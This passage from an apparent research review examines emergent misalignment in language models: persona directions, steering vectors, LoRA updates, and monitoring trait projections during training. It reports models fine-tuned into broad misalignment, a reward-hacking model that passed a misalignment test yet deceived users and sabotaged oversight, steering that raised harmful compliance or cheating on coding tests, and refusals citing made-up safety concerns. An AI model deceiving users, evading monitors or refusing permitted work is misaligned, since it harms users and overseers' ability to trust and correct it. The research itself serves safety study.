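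The autoencoder learned its latents from pre-training text, so this direction was not simply a by-product of comparing good and bad answers. It is therefore better evidence for a shared setting than a direction computed from the misaligned model.

Several latents other than the toxic persona latent represented kinds of sarcasm, and they had different effects. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for satire increased factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity on a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers.

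Further training could reverse the misalignment quickly. A model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are at least partly separate.

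The speed of such recoveries may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Open models and the texts behind the latents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this analysis on four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same area to remove changes that come only from the subject matter. They then steered the copies trained on good advice along promising latents, again allowing no more than 10% incoherent answers.

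| Model | Strongest latent, as labelled by the researchers | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

A single latent could therefore cause about as much misalignment as fine-tuning, or more, in three of the four models. But only Gemma 3's latent closely resembles the toxic persona. In Gemma 2, the three strongest latents each produced a different kind of answer to the same question: megalomania, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

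Most of the latents that rose during harmful training did not cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidates whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steering along about a fifth of them caused it. When they steered along random latents from the same pool of latents with large rises, misalignment averaged 0.2% or less. The size of a latent's rise did not predict how much misalignment it caused, so a large change in activity can be a side effect of training that has little influence on behaviour.

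Restoring suppressed latents also reduced misalignment. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, steering towards a latent for describing oneself as an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful latents. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and mocking commentary. These pages show what kinds of text the latents respond to, but not where any model learned them, because the models' pre-training data is not public.

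Training on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after the researchers turned the pages into replies to user questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They then asked another model to write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The misalignment rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages.

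Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pre-training to the assistant, rather than creating a new one. This would explain why a page about a villain has little effect, since nothing in it links the villain to the assistant. But the new examples also differed in style and format, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

### Whether different datasets lead to one direction

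If fine-tuning changes a shared setting, models trained on different bad examples should move in similar directions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found this for bad medical, financial and sports advice. They computed a misalignment direction from each model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions mostly had cosines above 0.8 with each other.

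According to Beckmann and Butlin, Turner and colleagues found that training reaches low error faster by changing a persona direction than by learning the narrow behaviour alone, which could explain why training takes this route. To give bad advice only on medical questions, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to restrict it to medicine. But if every training example is medical, the restriction doesn't improve the fit.

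In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules to find a narrower solution. None clearly fitted the training data as well as the broad solution while leaving the model better aligned on other questions. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but a narrower one may still exist.

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. The three datasets with similar directions all consist of people asking for advice. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. In a Qwen model of the same size, the cosine was only 0.46 between the direction from medical advice and the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. Rewriting advice as code also made training less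 effective, and misalignment fell by about half on average across all the changes of format they tried.

The low cosines are not decisive, because a direction computed from misaligned minus aligned answers may also capture their content or style, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out. Two such directions could differ because one model tends to write code and the other prose. But the medical model became more misaligned when Li, Dai and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from it. If that direction represented a shared malicious setting, removing it should have made the model less misaligned.

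They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. They gave the models 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way, and used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. The further a prompt was from those examples, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were instructed to be evil rather than fine-tuned did not show this pattern.

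The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for individual prompts. In the advice datasets, though not in insecure code, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more room to answer badly. Overall, the result fits the local-content account, which predicts that the change is strongest in familiar contexts. A uniform shift could produce a similar pattern only if some prompts happened to need a smaller push than others.

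### When a weight update acts like a steering vector

Fine-tuning changes weights and steering changes activations, but the two can have the same effect. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, the corrected output is

*Wx* + *sB*(*Ax*)

*A* reduces the input to a few numbers, *B* turns them back into a long vector, and *s* sets the scale. The rank is how many numbers there are in the middle. With a rank of 1, *A* is a single row **a** and *B* a single column **b**, so the correction adds

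*s*(**a** · *x*)**b**

The added vector always lies along **b**, and the input affects only its size and sign. Suppose *s* is 1 and **a** · *x* is 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 at three successive tokens. Adding this vector is then almost the same as steering along **b** at a strength of 1.5. Beckmann and Butlin note that if **b** is a persona direction, such fine-tuning amounts to permanent steering.

But if **a** · *x* is 1.5 on medical text and zero everywhere else, the same formula describes a local effect. The weights can therefore implement either a global state or local content, and finding out which one training has produced requires measurements across different texts. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains that steering is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant it adds regardless of its input, whereas a weight update generally produces a shift that varies with the input.

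Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, measured the vectors that LoRA adds in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose either risky or safe options, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. They recorded the added vector at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors could have pointed in many directions because the LoRA had a rank of 64, but the cosines between them almost always had an absolute value close to 1.

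This means the vectors lay along nearly the same line. They could still have differed in length, and some could have pointed the opposite way, because taking the absolute value hides a change of sign. A stronger test was to replace LoRA with a single trained vector, which did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to insecure code. After they fine-tuned one layer of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, 85% of its answers correctly described its code as insecure. The figure was 76% when they instead added a single vector extracted from the change, and 87% with a vector trained from scratch. Rank-1 fine-tuning can only add vectors along one line, so the finding is that variation in their size mattered little. They did not test whether the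 model had become malicious in general.

A constant vector works less well in other cases:

- Some tasks used a codename for a city or a mathematical function. Wang, Engels and colleagues added their trained vectors only at the codename, which is closer to redefining a word than to setting a global state.
- On mathematical reasoning, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that a single vector often matched full training. Where it fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap, so some of what training teaches seems to depend on the input.
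- Zhang and colleagues compared how harmful fine-tuning changed activity on training prompts and on test prompts. The changes overlapped moderately to highly, but they were not identical.

A fixed vector can also have effects that depend on context. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained one to make Gemma take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector to the final token every time, and the model responded correctly to the trigger in almost all new examples of the task. The vector seems to work by changing attention so that the trigger, when present, affects the output. But the model could not report that it had a trigger, whether it was trained with LoRA or with the vector.

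Even a constant shift in a model's activations can carry specific content, so it need not be a global state. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent could often work out what a model had learned in narrow fine-tuning by examining the bias that training left in the model's activations. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that adding one did little to produce the other behaviour.

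### Monitoring the projections during training

A developer can use a trait direction to watch for unwanted changes while a model trains. The usual approach is to save copies of the model along the way, run each on the same prompts and compare the average projection with its starting value:

change = mean projection now − mean projection before training

A rise along a malice direction during fine-tuning would be a warning that the model may be becoming more malicious. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced persona vectors, could predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning from such shifts. They also report that the traits moved together, so a rise along one trait's direction may partly reflect a change in another trait.

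Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data to test how sensitive a reading of the toxic persona latent could be. The latent's activation rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The reading is therefore sensitive, but because each mixture produced a separate model, the experiment does not show that the latent would rise before misaligned answers appeared during a single training run.

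The models passed the behavioural test, so the rise at 5% could have been a useful warning or a false alarm. A rise was clearly a useful warning in the case of a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona reading had risen, and in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

Vetter and colleagues trained models on the web pages that most activated a harmful latent. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in 8 of those its increase was among the 200 largest. Yet training on human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment, so a rise in a harmful latent may show only that the model was trained on text about villains.

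Developers who watch only one direction are also likely to miss problems. The toxic persona latent does not drive factual errors, and the strongest harmful latent differs between models. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. To choose an alarm threshold, developers would need to know the rates of false alarms and misses over many ordinary training runs, including ones that end well. Results from models deliberately trained on bad examples are a poor substitute for these rates.

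### Trait directions in pre-training

Fine-tuning can only recruit a direction that already exists. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for trait directions in 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its pre-training. They asked each copy to continue texts about a character called Alex, described as having a trait or its opposite, and computed a direction from each contrast. The four traits were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

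Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training. They may have formed earlier, but the model could not yet write well enough for the method to work. Steering towards evil reached nearly its full effect within about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pre-training.

The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training, yet they could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training mainly changed how readily the model expressed the traits. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced evil and sycophantic behaviour, but the directions remained usable.

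The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, where the researchers could extract directions from the first available copy, saved 1.4% of the way through training. But evil directions extracted during the first 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant. An early direction therefore does not always work later in training, and a developer monitoring a long training run would need to recompute it from time to time.

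These findings support the idea that fine-tuning uses directions the model already has. They do not show that those directions are global states, since pre-training would also produce them under the local-content account.

### Claude's emotion readings after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They used the same emotion directions for both versions, assuming the directions had kept their meaning. They took the readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. Some prompts were neutral, and others were emotionally difficult, such as a question about how Claude feels about Anthropic retiring it.

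Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. It lowered them for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The changes were very similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Readings before and after training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so much of the original pattern remained.

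Adding a constant vector would produce roughly this result. If training added the same vector **b** to the activity on every prompt, the projection on an emotion direction **e** would always change by **b** · **e**. The changes across emotions would then be identical for both kinds of prompt, and their correlation would be 1. The observed correlation is close to 1, but the changes were somewhat larger on challenging prompts, so part of the effect depends on context.

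A simpler explanation is that post-training may have taught Claude to be more measured with everyone, which would shift the readings consistently without any persistent mood. For instance, after a user called it perfect, the earlier version replied that it was flattered, while the final version replied that such praise made it uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues think that activity at the colon, especially in later layers, reflects the tone of Claude's upcoming reply, and the changes were largest in those layers. Taking readings on text in which the assistant plays no part would be a better test of a global shift.

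### One setting or many separate lessons

A trait direction might only summarise many separate changes. Training could make a model more deceptive, more sycophantic and more hostile through different mechanisms, and the average of those changes would still be a direction. Steering along that average would produce all the behaviours, because it would contain a little of each change. Successful steering along a direction computed from a misaligned model therefore cannot rule out separate mechanisms.

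Domingues and colleagues provide the best evidence that the behaviours can change separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. To compare behaviours that start at different rates, they calculated each rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

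For example, if a behaviour rises from 50% to 75%, the shift is 0.5. The table gives average shifts across the datasets for some of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
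| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose a lot while the other behaviours hardly changed. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% depending on the model, so its increases are proportionally smaller than they may appear. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

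Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest this is because LoRA could not reach part of its unusual architecture. That may not fully explain the result, because LoRA did modify the multi-layer perceptrons in all 64 layers, and Wang, Engels and colleagues added a nearly constant vector in Gemma by modifying just one.

The standard eight-question test misses many of these differences. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical test scores, the median gap on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28, four times what measurement noise would produce. Still, the test score accounted for about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours, which is a lot if they change independently. It predicted hostility to humans and abusive language well, but sycophancy and deception much less well.

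A single setting could explain some of the remaining variation if each behaviour responded to it at a different point. But if both behaviours rise with the setting, the dataset that moves it further should increase both more. A single setting therefore could not explain one dataset increasing deception more while another increased discrimination more in the same model. The reported averages suggest such a reversal, since insecure code is associated with a shift of 0.18 in discrimination and one mathematics dataset with a shift of 0.31 in deception. A proper test would compare both behaviours for pairs of datasets within each model.

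The best evidence for a shared cause comes from Nadaf's experiments on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, so any difference in the model's activity came from that description. These differences lay in similar small sets of directions across four subject areas, including code and sport. The average overlap between these sets was 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and chance would give less than 0.001.

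Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Since Nadaf found these directions before any harmful training, they cannot be just a summary of what the training did.

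But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from bad examples altogether rather than preventing the narrow behaviour from generalising. Nadaf also removed several directions at once, so the result is better evidence for a small group of shared directions than for a single malice direction. This is consistent with the different latents found by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues, and the training data could determine which of the shared directions change.

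## Shared computation or word choice as the route to behaviour

A direction may change many behaviours by altering how later layers process their input, or only by making certain words more likely. For example, a model that has written "I can't" will usually go on to refuse.

Shared computation and word choice are hard to separate as routes to behaviour because a language model's only output is tokens. If a shared computation makes a model more likely to refuse, it also makes words such as "I can't" more likely. Testing the word-choice account therefore requires specifying a limited set of words in advance and predicting that steering will stop working when their scores are held fixed.

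### How adding a vector changes the odds of words

To choose the next token, a model compares its final residual stream activity h with a fixed vector u for each token. The dot product u · h is the token's score, or logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. For two tokens, the log-odds are therefore

log(p₁ / p₂) = h · (u₁ − u₂)

Adding αv to h gives

(h + αv) · (u₁ − u₂) = h · (u₁ − u₂) + α v · (u₁ − u₂)

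The log-odds shift by α v · (u₁ − u₂), which does not depend on h and so is the same in every context. In the toy model with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), suppose u₁ = (1, 2, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 1). Then u₁ − u₂ = (1, 1, −1), and its dot product with v is 1.4. With α = 1.5, the shift is 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about 8.

A constant shift can still have very different effects on the text. If the first token started at odds of 1 to 2, its odds are now about 4 to 1. If it started at 1 to 10,000, the model will still almost never write it. So steering's success in some contexts and failure in others is no evidence against word choice.

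*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of text expressing joy, depression or evil follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Its theory predicts this curve from how the model converts scores into probabilities, so a sudden change in behaviour does not show that the model has switched states.

The formula leaves out normalisation and the effect of later layers. Models normalise the residual stream before computing the scores, so the same push changes the scores less when the stream vector has a larger norm. When a researcher steers at an earlier layer, all the later layers also process the push. The original push still reaches the final layer, because layers only add to the stream. Steering at any layer therefore has some direct effect on the word scores, but it is not yet known how much of the change in behaviour this effect explains.

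Emotion directions favour words that fit the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the calm direction raises the scores of "relax" and "enjoyed" and lowers the score of "desperate". But such words do not explain why steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more on coding tests while its tone stayed even. Word choice could still explain the cheating if steering also raised the scores of unemotional words such as "shortcut", so it would be worth repeating the coding tests with the scores of both kinds of word held fixed.

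### Words that open a refusal

The word-choice account looks most plausible for refusal, because refusals are formulaic. Sun and colleagues found that 83.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals begin with "I", compared with 4.6% of its compliant answers. "I can't" appears in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant answers, while "Here" appears in 19.1% of the compliant ones. They identified 21 such signature tokens, each common in one kind of answer and rare or absent in the other.

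They then measured how arousal steering changed the scores of these tokens at the start of answers to harmful requests. The log-odds in the table compare refusal tokens with compliance tokens.

| Arousal steering | Change in log-odds | Probability that the answer opens with a refusal token | Requests for which a refusal token is the likeliest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 96.8% | 97% |
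| −0.10 | +1.89 | 92.5% | 94% |
| None | 0 | 89.6% | 91% |
| +0.10 | −2.18 | 86.0% | 88% |
| +0.30 | −5.63 | 65.4% | 68% |

The probability of a refusal token closely follows the share of requests that Llama actually refuses, and is always 2.5 to 6 points higher. The log-odds also change roughly in proportion to the steering strength, as the formula predicts. But later layers would probably also respond proportionally to a small push, so this proportionality does not show that the effect is direct.

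A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect is much too small to explain the measured shift. On the arousal axis, the vectors of the refusal tokens average −0.007 and those of the compliance tokens about 0. If the steering strengths are in raw units, adding 0.30 at each of 32 layers comes to at most 9.6, and the formula gives a shift of 9.6 × (−0.007), or about −0.07. The measured shift was about 80 times as large. The angle that Sun and colleagues report between the two groups of tokens implies a wider gap in arousal, but the resulting shift would still be only about −0.9. Both figures are approximate, because normalisation could change the scale and individual tokens may differ widely from the averages. Still, later layers probably produce most of the change in the tokens' scores.

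Two further results fit the word-choice account but give it little support. Sun and colleagues found that the neurons that most promote refusal words tend to write in the direction of low arousal, but disabling 500 of these neurons reduced refusal by only about 5%. The researchers also put gloomy sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead" before requests. These sentences moved the model's activity towards unpleasant, low-arousal emotion, and the one that moved it furthest raised refusals by 30%. But such a sentence changes much else about a prompt, so the higher refusal rate may have another cause.

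### Freezing the scores of those words

Sun and colleagues tested the account by fixing the scores of the 21 tokens. They recorded each token's score at the first position of the answer and used it to replace the model's computed score at every later position. Without steering, this reduced refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random tokens made no difference. With arousal steering at −0.10, which increases refusal, fixing the original 21 tokens' scores reduced the rate from 90.0% to 44.0%. They conclude that both the ordinary refusals and the steering effect collapse when these scores are fixed.

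Freezing the scores removed most ordinary refusals but increased the effect of steering. Steering raised the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points when the scores were free to change and by 18 points when they were frozen. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the unfrozen rate was already 86.5% before steering and had little room to rise. In log-odds, which correct for this, the effect still more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.80.

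The interpretation of the remaining 18 points depends on whether steering was on when the researchers recorded the scores for the steered run, which the paper does not report. If it was on, the frozen scores already included the effect of steering. At the first position, steering at −0.10 multiplies the odds of refusal tokens over compliance tokens by about 6.6, and freezing would have carried that advantage through the whole answer, so word choice alone could explain the difference. If steering was off, the extra refusals must have come from either words outside the set of 21 or a change in how the model processed the request.

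Freezing the scores also disrupts the text more than the random control does. The score of "I" is high at the start of a refusal, and freezing keeps it high in the middle of every later sentence, where the word rarely belongs. Some answers may no longer be refusals only because they are incoherent. Random tokens nearly always have low scores, so freezing those scores changes little. Words as common as "I", such as "the" and "to", would be a fairer control.

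A cleaner test would run an unsteered copy of the model on the same text and take the 21 scores from that copy at each step. The scores could still vary from step to step, but steering could not affect them. Any remaining steering effect would have to come from something other than changes in those scores.

Even a clear result for refusal might not extend to other behaviours. Sun and colleagues found that a direction built to control refusal is almost perpendicular (86.5 degrees) to the plane of valence and arousal. Steering with it at a strength of −0.30 cut refusals of harmful requests to 2%, much lower than arousal steering did at the same strength. A model can evidently reach one behaviour in several ways, and emotional words may be involved in only some of them.

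### How later layers process the push

Beckmann and Butlin argue against word choice as the route to behaviour because persona steering hardly works in late layers. This argument holds only if a vector from the middle of the network keeps its meaning near the end.

That assumption is doubtful. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report when it is being steered. Later layers rotated the injected vectors towards a shared direction, and a fixed linear transformation predicted the result. When the researchers added an original vector directly at the last layer, the probability that the model reported steering was only 0.326, compared with 0.309 for random noise. A persona direction could likewise fail in late layers because it is the wrong vector there, even if adding it in the middle layers changes behaviour by eventually favouring certain words.

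Steering at a late layer can work well when the vector is trained for the purpose. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector for one layer at a time to make two models better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

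One opening word can therefore change how well a model solves a problem, even if the word has no obvious connection with that behaviour. This makes word choice a more serious explanation for broad effects than it may seem.

Vectors trained at other layers worked differently. The second-to-last-layer vector acted partly on the words directly and partly through the multi-layer perceptron, and it kept more than half of its gain when it bypassed attention. It made words about process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". Vectors at all earlier layers produced similar average changes in the final activity, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. Those changes had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the change from the last-layer vector. The last-layer vector was much less effective in Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect of the opening word depends on the model.

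In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of steering on refusal through the intervening layers. They steered three small open models to refuse harmless requests or to answer harmful ones. At each step they also ran the model unsteered on the same text, so they could hold one kind of activity at its unsteered value. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a head reads, and the values determine what it copies from them.

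| What the researchers shielded from steering | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 9% |
| Attention values, including changes passed on by earlier layers | 64% |
| Attention values, from the steering vector's direct effect only | 47% |
| Multi-layer perceptrons, from the steering vector's direct effect only | 45% |

Refusal steering thus changes what attention heads pass on much more than where they attend. The direct effect on the values is that each head turns the steering vector into another vector, whose direction is the same whatever the text. Cheng and colleagues compared these new vectors with the vocabulary and found that the one from a head in Gemma 2 2B matched words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". In some cases the original steering vector matched no recognisable words, and the words appeared only after the heads had transformed it.

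This finding falls between the two accounts. Later layers process the push, so the direct formula is not enough. But much of that processing turns one constant vector into another that favours words about refusing, which is a much smaller change than reorganising how a model processes a request. The perceptrons matter about as much and could be doing something more complicated, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine them in detail.

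They also compared three refusal vectors that they had found by different methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, so quite different directions can produce the same behaviour through mostly the same connections. A global state would instead require one direction to affect several behaviours through shared connections. Tracing how a single emotion vector affects both refusal and sycophancy would test this.

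Attention patterns may matter more for other kinds of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes how steering and attention interact as unclear, and proposes a way to limit the rerouting of attention when researchers steer the queries.

### Steering the options instead of the answer

Researchers can rule out a direct effect on the answer's words by steering only the prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), using a direction for how strongly a model prefers a task. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, drawn from 6,000 that ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests, and had each model choose one to complete. From these choices they estimated the strength of each model's preference for every task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activity at the end of the prompt.

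On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the training data excluded a whole topic, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model did worse, which suggests that the direction contains more than a description of the task.

In the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the steering strength went from −0.06 to +0.06 times the usual activation norm, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The researchers picked this range after seeing the results, but the change is too large for that to explain it.

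Steering cannot have produced this result by directly shifting word scores, because the researchers added nothing at the tokens where Gemma wrote its answer. Each task also appeared in both positions, so no fixed word could favour the steered one. Attention must have carried the altered activity forward, and later layers must have used it to choose. Steering worked at layers 17 to 26 and was strongest at layer 23, whereas the preference probe generalised best at layer 32.

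But this is evidence against word choice rather than for a global state, because the effect depends on the steering staying attached to one of the two tasks, much as it did when Sofroniew and colleagues steered the names of activities.

In long business prompts, the effect of steering also depended on which passage was steered. One prompt had an ethical problem buried in it, an executive tipping off a friend about a secret takeover, and a matching version had a routine detail instead. When Gilg and colleagues steered negatively on the routine detail, Gemma invented an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt.

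The same direction also has wide effects when researchers add it at every token. At a strength of +0.05, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. At −0.05, it refused some harmless requests, citing made-up safety concerns. Positive steering also sometimes led it to refuse work, but because the work was supposedly beneath it. Since steering in either direction can produce refusals, for opposite reasons, a preference for refusal words is unlikely to explain these effects.

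### Preference readings under another persona

If a persona changes how a model evaluates things, a preference probe should give different readings for the same task under different personas. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They supplied an answer that carried out each request and read the probe at the end of the answer. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones with the default assistant and 1.15 higher with an evil persona.

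The words of the persona prompt alone could have caused this reversal. To check, the researchers applied the probe from the text-encoding model to the same conversations. The difference was −3.23 for the assistant and −1.01 for the evil persona, so it shifted in the same direction but did not reverse. Aura, a persona that claims to have experiences, also narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it. The reversal seems to reflect the evil persona's values rather than the presence of a persona.

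The result is fragile, though, because the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's answer. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but harmful tasks did not come out ahead.

Smaller changes to the character gave more consistent results. The researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. The probe reading changed more for the task matching that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

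Personas also share some of the same computation. Gilg and colleagues steered six prompted personas with the direction they had found in the default assistant, and the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% to about 95% on average. They could steer the evil persona towards helpful tasks, so the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt. The probe's predictions for the evil persona had a correlation of only 0.24 with that persona's actual preferences, but the default assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's.

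This sharing may not be general. The same steering method had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant could not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Personas may be more separate in the larger model, or fine-tuning may create differences that prompts do not.

### Truth readings that follow the role

Classifier readings of truth also depend on the role the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activity as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a factual question. In some training examples, the user had declared an "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed, so the classifier had to identify the true answer even when the expected reply was the false one.

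They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so false answers now read as true. Gemma's behaviour changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

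Scripts from other models had similar effects, so the model did not have to write the conversation itself. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories on similar subjects had much weaker effects, which suggests that the role matters more than the topic.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play rather than a change of belief. The readings fit both the gateway hypothesis and local content, so they cannot show which is right, particularly because the researchers took them after the answer token was in place.

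A steering experiment in the same study does bear on word choice. It used a direction at the token before the answer, where the direction predicts whether the model will say yes or no. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. Under the direct formula, the effect could not reverse, because the sign of v · (u₁ − u₂) is fixed and normalisation cannot change it. Later layers must have given the same steering opposite effects in the two contexts. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation, so this evidence comes from a single case.

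### Circuits for emotional expression

Another way to study the route is to look for the parts of a model that produce emotional text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did this in Llama 3.2 3B for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotional words and told the model to reply to each one once in each emotion. They then computed a direction for each emotion. They ranked neurons by how much they write along that direction, and attention heads by how much disabling each head lowered the reading along it.

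A few components produced most of the emotion reading. Disabling the top two to four neurons in each layer reduced it sharply, and disabling many more had little further effect. For neurons, this result partly follows from the method, which ranks them by their contribution to the reading.

The better evidence comes from activating the components. With no instruction about emotion, adding activity typical of an emotion to the selected neurons and heads produced replies in the intended style 99.65% of the time, according to a language model judge. Ordinary steering did so 91.22% of the time. Most of the gap came from surprise, where the success rates were 100% and 67.71% respectively.

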